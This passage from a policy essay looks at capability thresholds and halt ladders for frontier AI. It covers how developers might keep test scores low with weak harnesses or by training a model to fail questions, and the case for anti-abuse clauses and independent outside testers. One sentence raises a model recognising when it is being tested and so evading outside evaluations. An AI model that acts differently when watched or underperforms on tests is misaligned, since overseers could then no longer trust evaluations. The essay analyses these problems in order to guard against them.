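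Apollo wants developers to tell government AI safety institutes about such an ability as soon as they find it and before releasing the model. Each institute would then warn the others that could keep the information secure. Developers could also use these abilities as finer triggers in their safety frameworks. On a halt ladder, they would add rungs between, say, outside testing at 70 and the halt at 85.

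More rungs give developers more triggers to stay just below and more results to dispute. This matters less when the response is mild, because few companies would distort a model's training to avoid writing a report. A more serious problem is that the list might be wrong. If a model can reach the dangerous ability without one of the supposed precursors, the absence of that precursor will reassure people when it shouldn't. Whoever writes the list also has a good deal of power. Apollo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should lead the early work towards a consensus. But of the 98 statements that Schuett and colleagues put to experts, the experts most firmly rejected the one saying that AI companies alone should set thresholds.

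### General standards and an outside tester

Somebody will find a way to keep a measurement low, however carefully the parties choose what to measure. Tax authorities deal with this problem by adding a general standard to their detailed rules. Under Britain's general anti-abuse rule, which dates from 2013, officials can cancel the benefit of a tax arrangement if nobody could reasonably regard entering into it as reasonable. They must first seek the opinion of an independent panel, which the courts must take into account.

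A similar clause in a halt ladder could provide that a model meets a trigger if its official result seriously understates what it can do. The clause should apply to a developer that tests with a weak harness, trains the model to fail particular questions, or moves its gains into abilities the test leaves out, but not to one that simply stops training at 84.

The American law on cash deposits depends on the depositor's purpose. The clause would be easier to enforce if it depended only on effect. It would then treat careless and cunning developers alike, which seems fair for a halt because a halt is meant to prevent harm, not to punish. But a regulator should have to show intent before imposing fines.

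The burden of proof matters too, because it determines what happens when a test result is doubtful. A guard band in effect places that burden on the developer, since halting at a reading of 78.4 amounts to requiring 95 percent confidence that the true score is below 85. The burden would be heavy for a small company, and some dangers have no test that could meet such a standard. The rule-maker could apply the requirement only to models above a compute threshold.

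None of this works if only the developer does the measuring. The statement with the most support in the expert survey, averaging 1.56 on a scale from −2 to 2, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds.

An outside tester also makes half-hearted testing easier to detect. Suppose a developer's weak tests lower its readings by six points on average, and each side's test has a standard deviation of four points. The gap between two readings then has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. To keep the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, an investigator would have to ignore any gap below 9.3 points, so one test by each side would expose the developer only 28 percent of the time. If each side averaged five tests, a gap of 4.2 points would be enough to raise the alarm, and the chance of exposure would rise to about 77 percent.

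Some outside testing already happens. Britain's AI Security Institute and METR were among the evaluators that tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before their release in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But Anthropic invited them, and a company that expected a bad result could choose not to invite anyone. Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill for access may also hesitate to publish a finding that would shut the developer down. Under a halt ladder, the regulator should choose the tester and developers should pay into a common fund, so that no company hires its own tester.

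Outside testers also have limits. They can share the developer's mistakes, and a model that recognises when it is being tested may recognise their tests too. They also need the most capable version of the model, including its best tools, which a company has good reason to worry about sharing. Experts disagreed sharply about whether testers need official accreditation. Accreditation would help keep out firms that are incompetent or too friendly with developers, but a long approval process might leave too few testers for the work.

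### Discretion against predictability

A fixed number is predictable, so companies can plan for it. A new official can't quietly change it, and everyone can see whether the regulator has applied it. But a company can design around it, as Nvidia did. A general standard is harder to design around, but companies can't be sure in advance what it forbids, and an official may use it to favour one firm over another.

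Experts haven't settled how thresholds should work. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, almost a third of those asked whether thresholds should be numerical neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. The second most divisive statement was that capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses. Respondents from companies were also much less keen on having to notify an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold, averaging 0.5 against 1.33 for everyone else.

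A rule-maker can get much of the benefit of both fixed rules and discretion by allowing discretion mainly in one direction. Officials could apply a rung early on their own authority if they had evidence that a model's score understated its danger, as the EU can designate a model below its compute threshold. They would have to give reasons, and the decision would lapse after a fixed period unless an independent panel confirmed it. They could not raise a rung's threshold alone, and nobody could raise one while a model was waiting for its result. Companies would still face some uncertainty, but they could reduce it by describing a planned model and asking for an advance ruling, as taxpayers can in many countries.

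This arrangement leans towards caution, and governments could abuse it. An administration that disliked a company could impose repeated temporary halts. The panel is meant to prevent that, so its members need secure terms and access to the full evidence. A country without independent courts would struggle to create such a panel, so a fixed number might be safer there.

Two rival governments with no court above them would not trust each other to use such discretion fairly. An international ladder would therefore have to rely mostly on cumulative triggers and guard bands, which the governments can set as numbers before either has a model near the top. A joint technical body with narrow powers, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, could make the remaining judgements.
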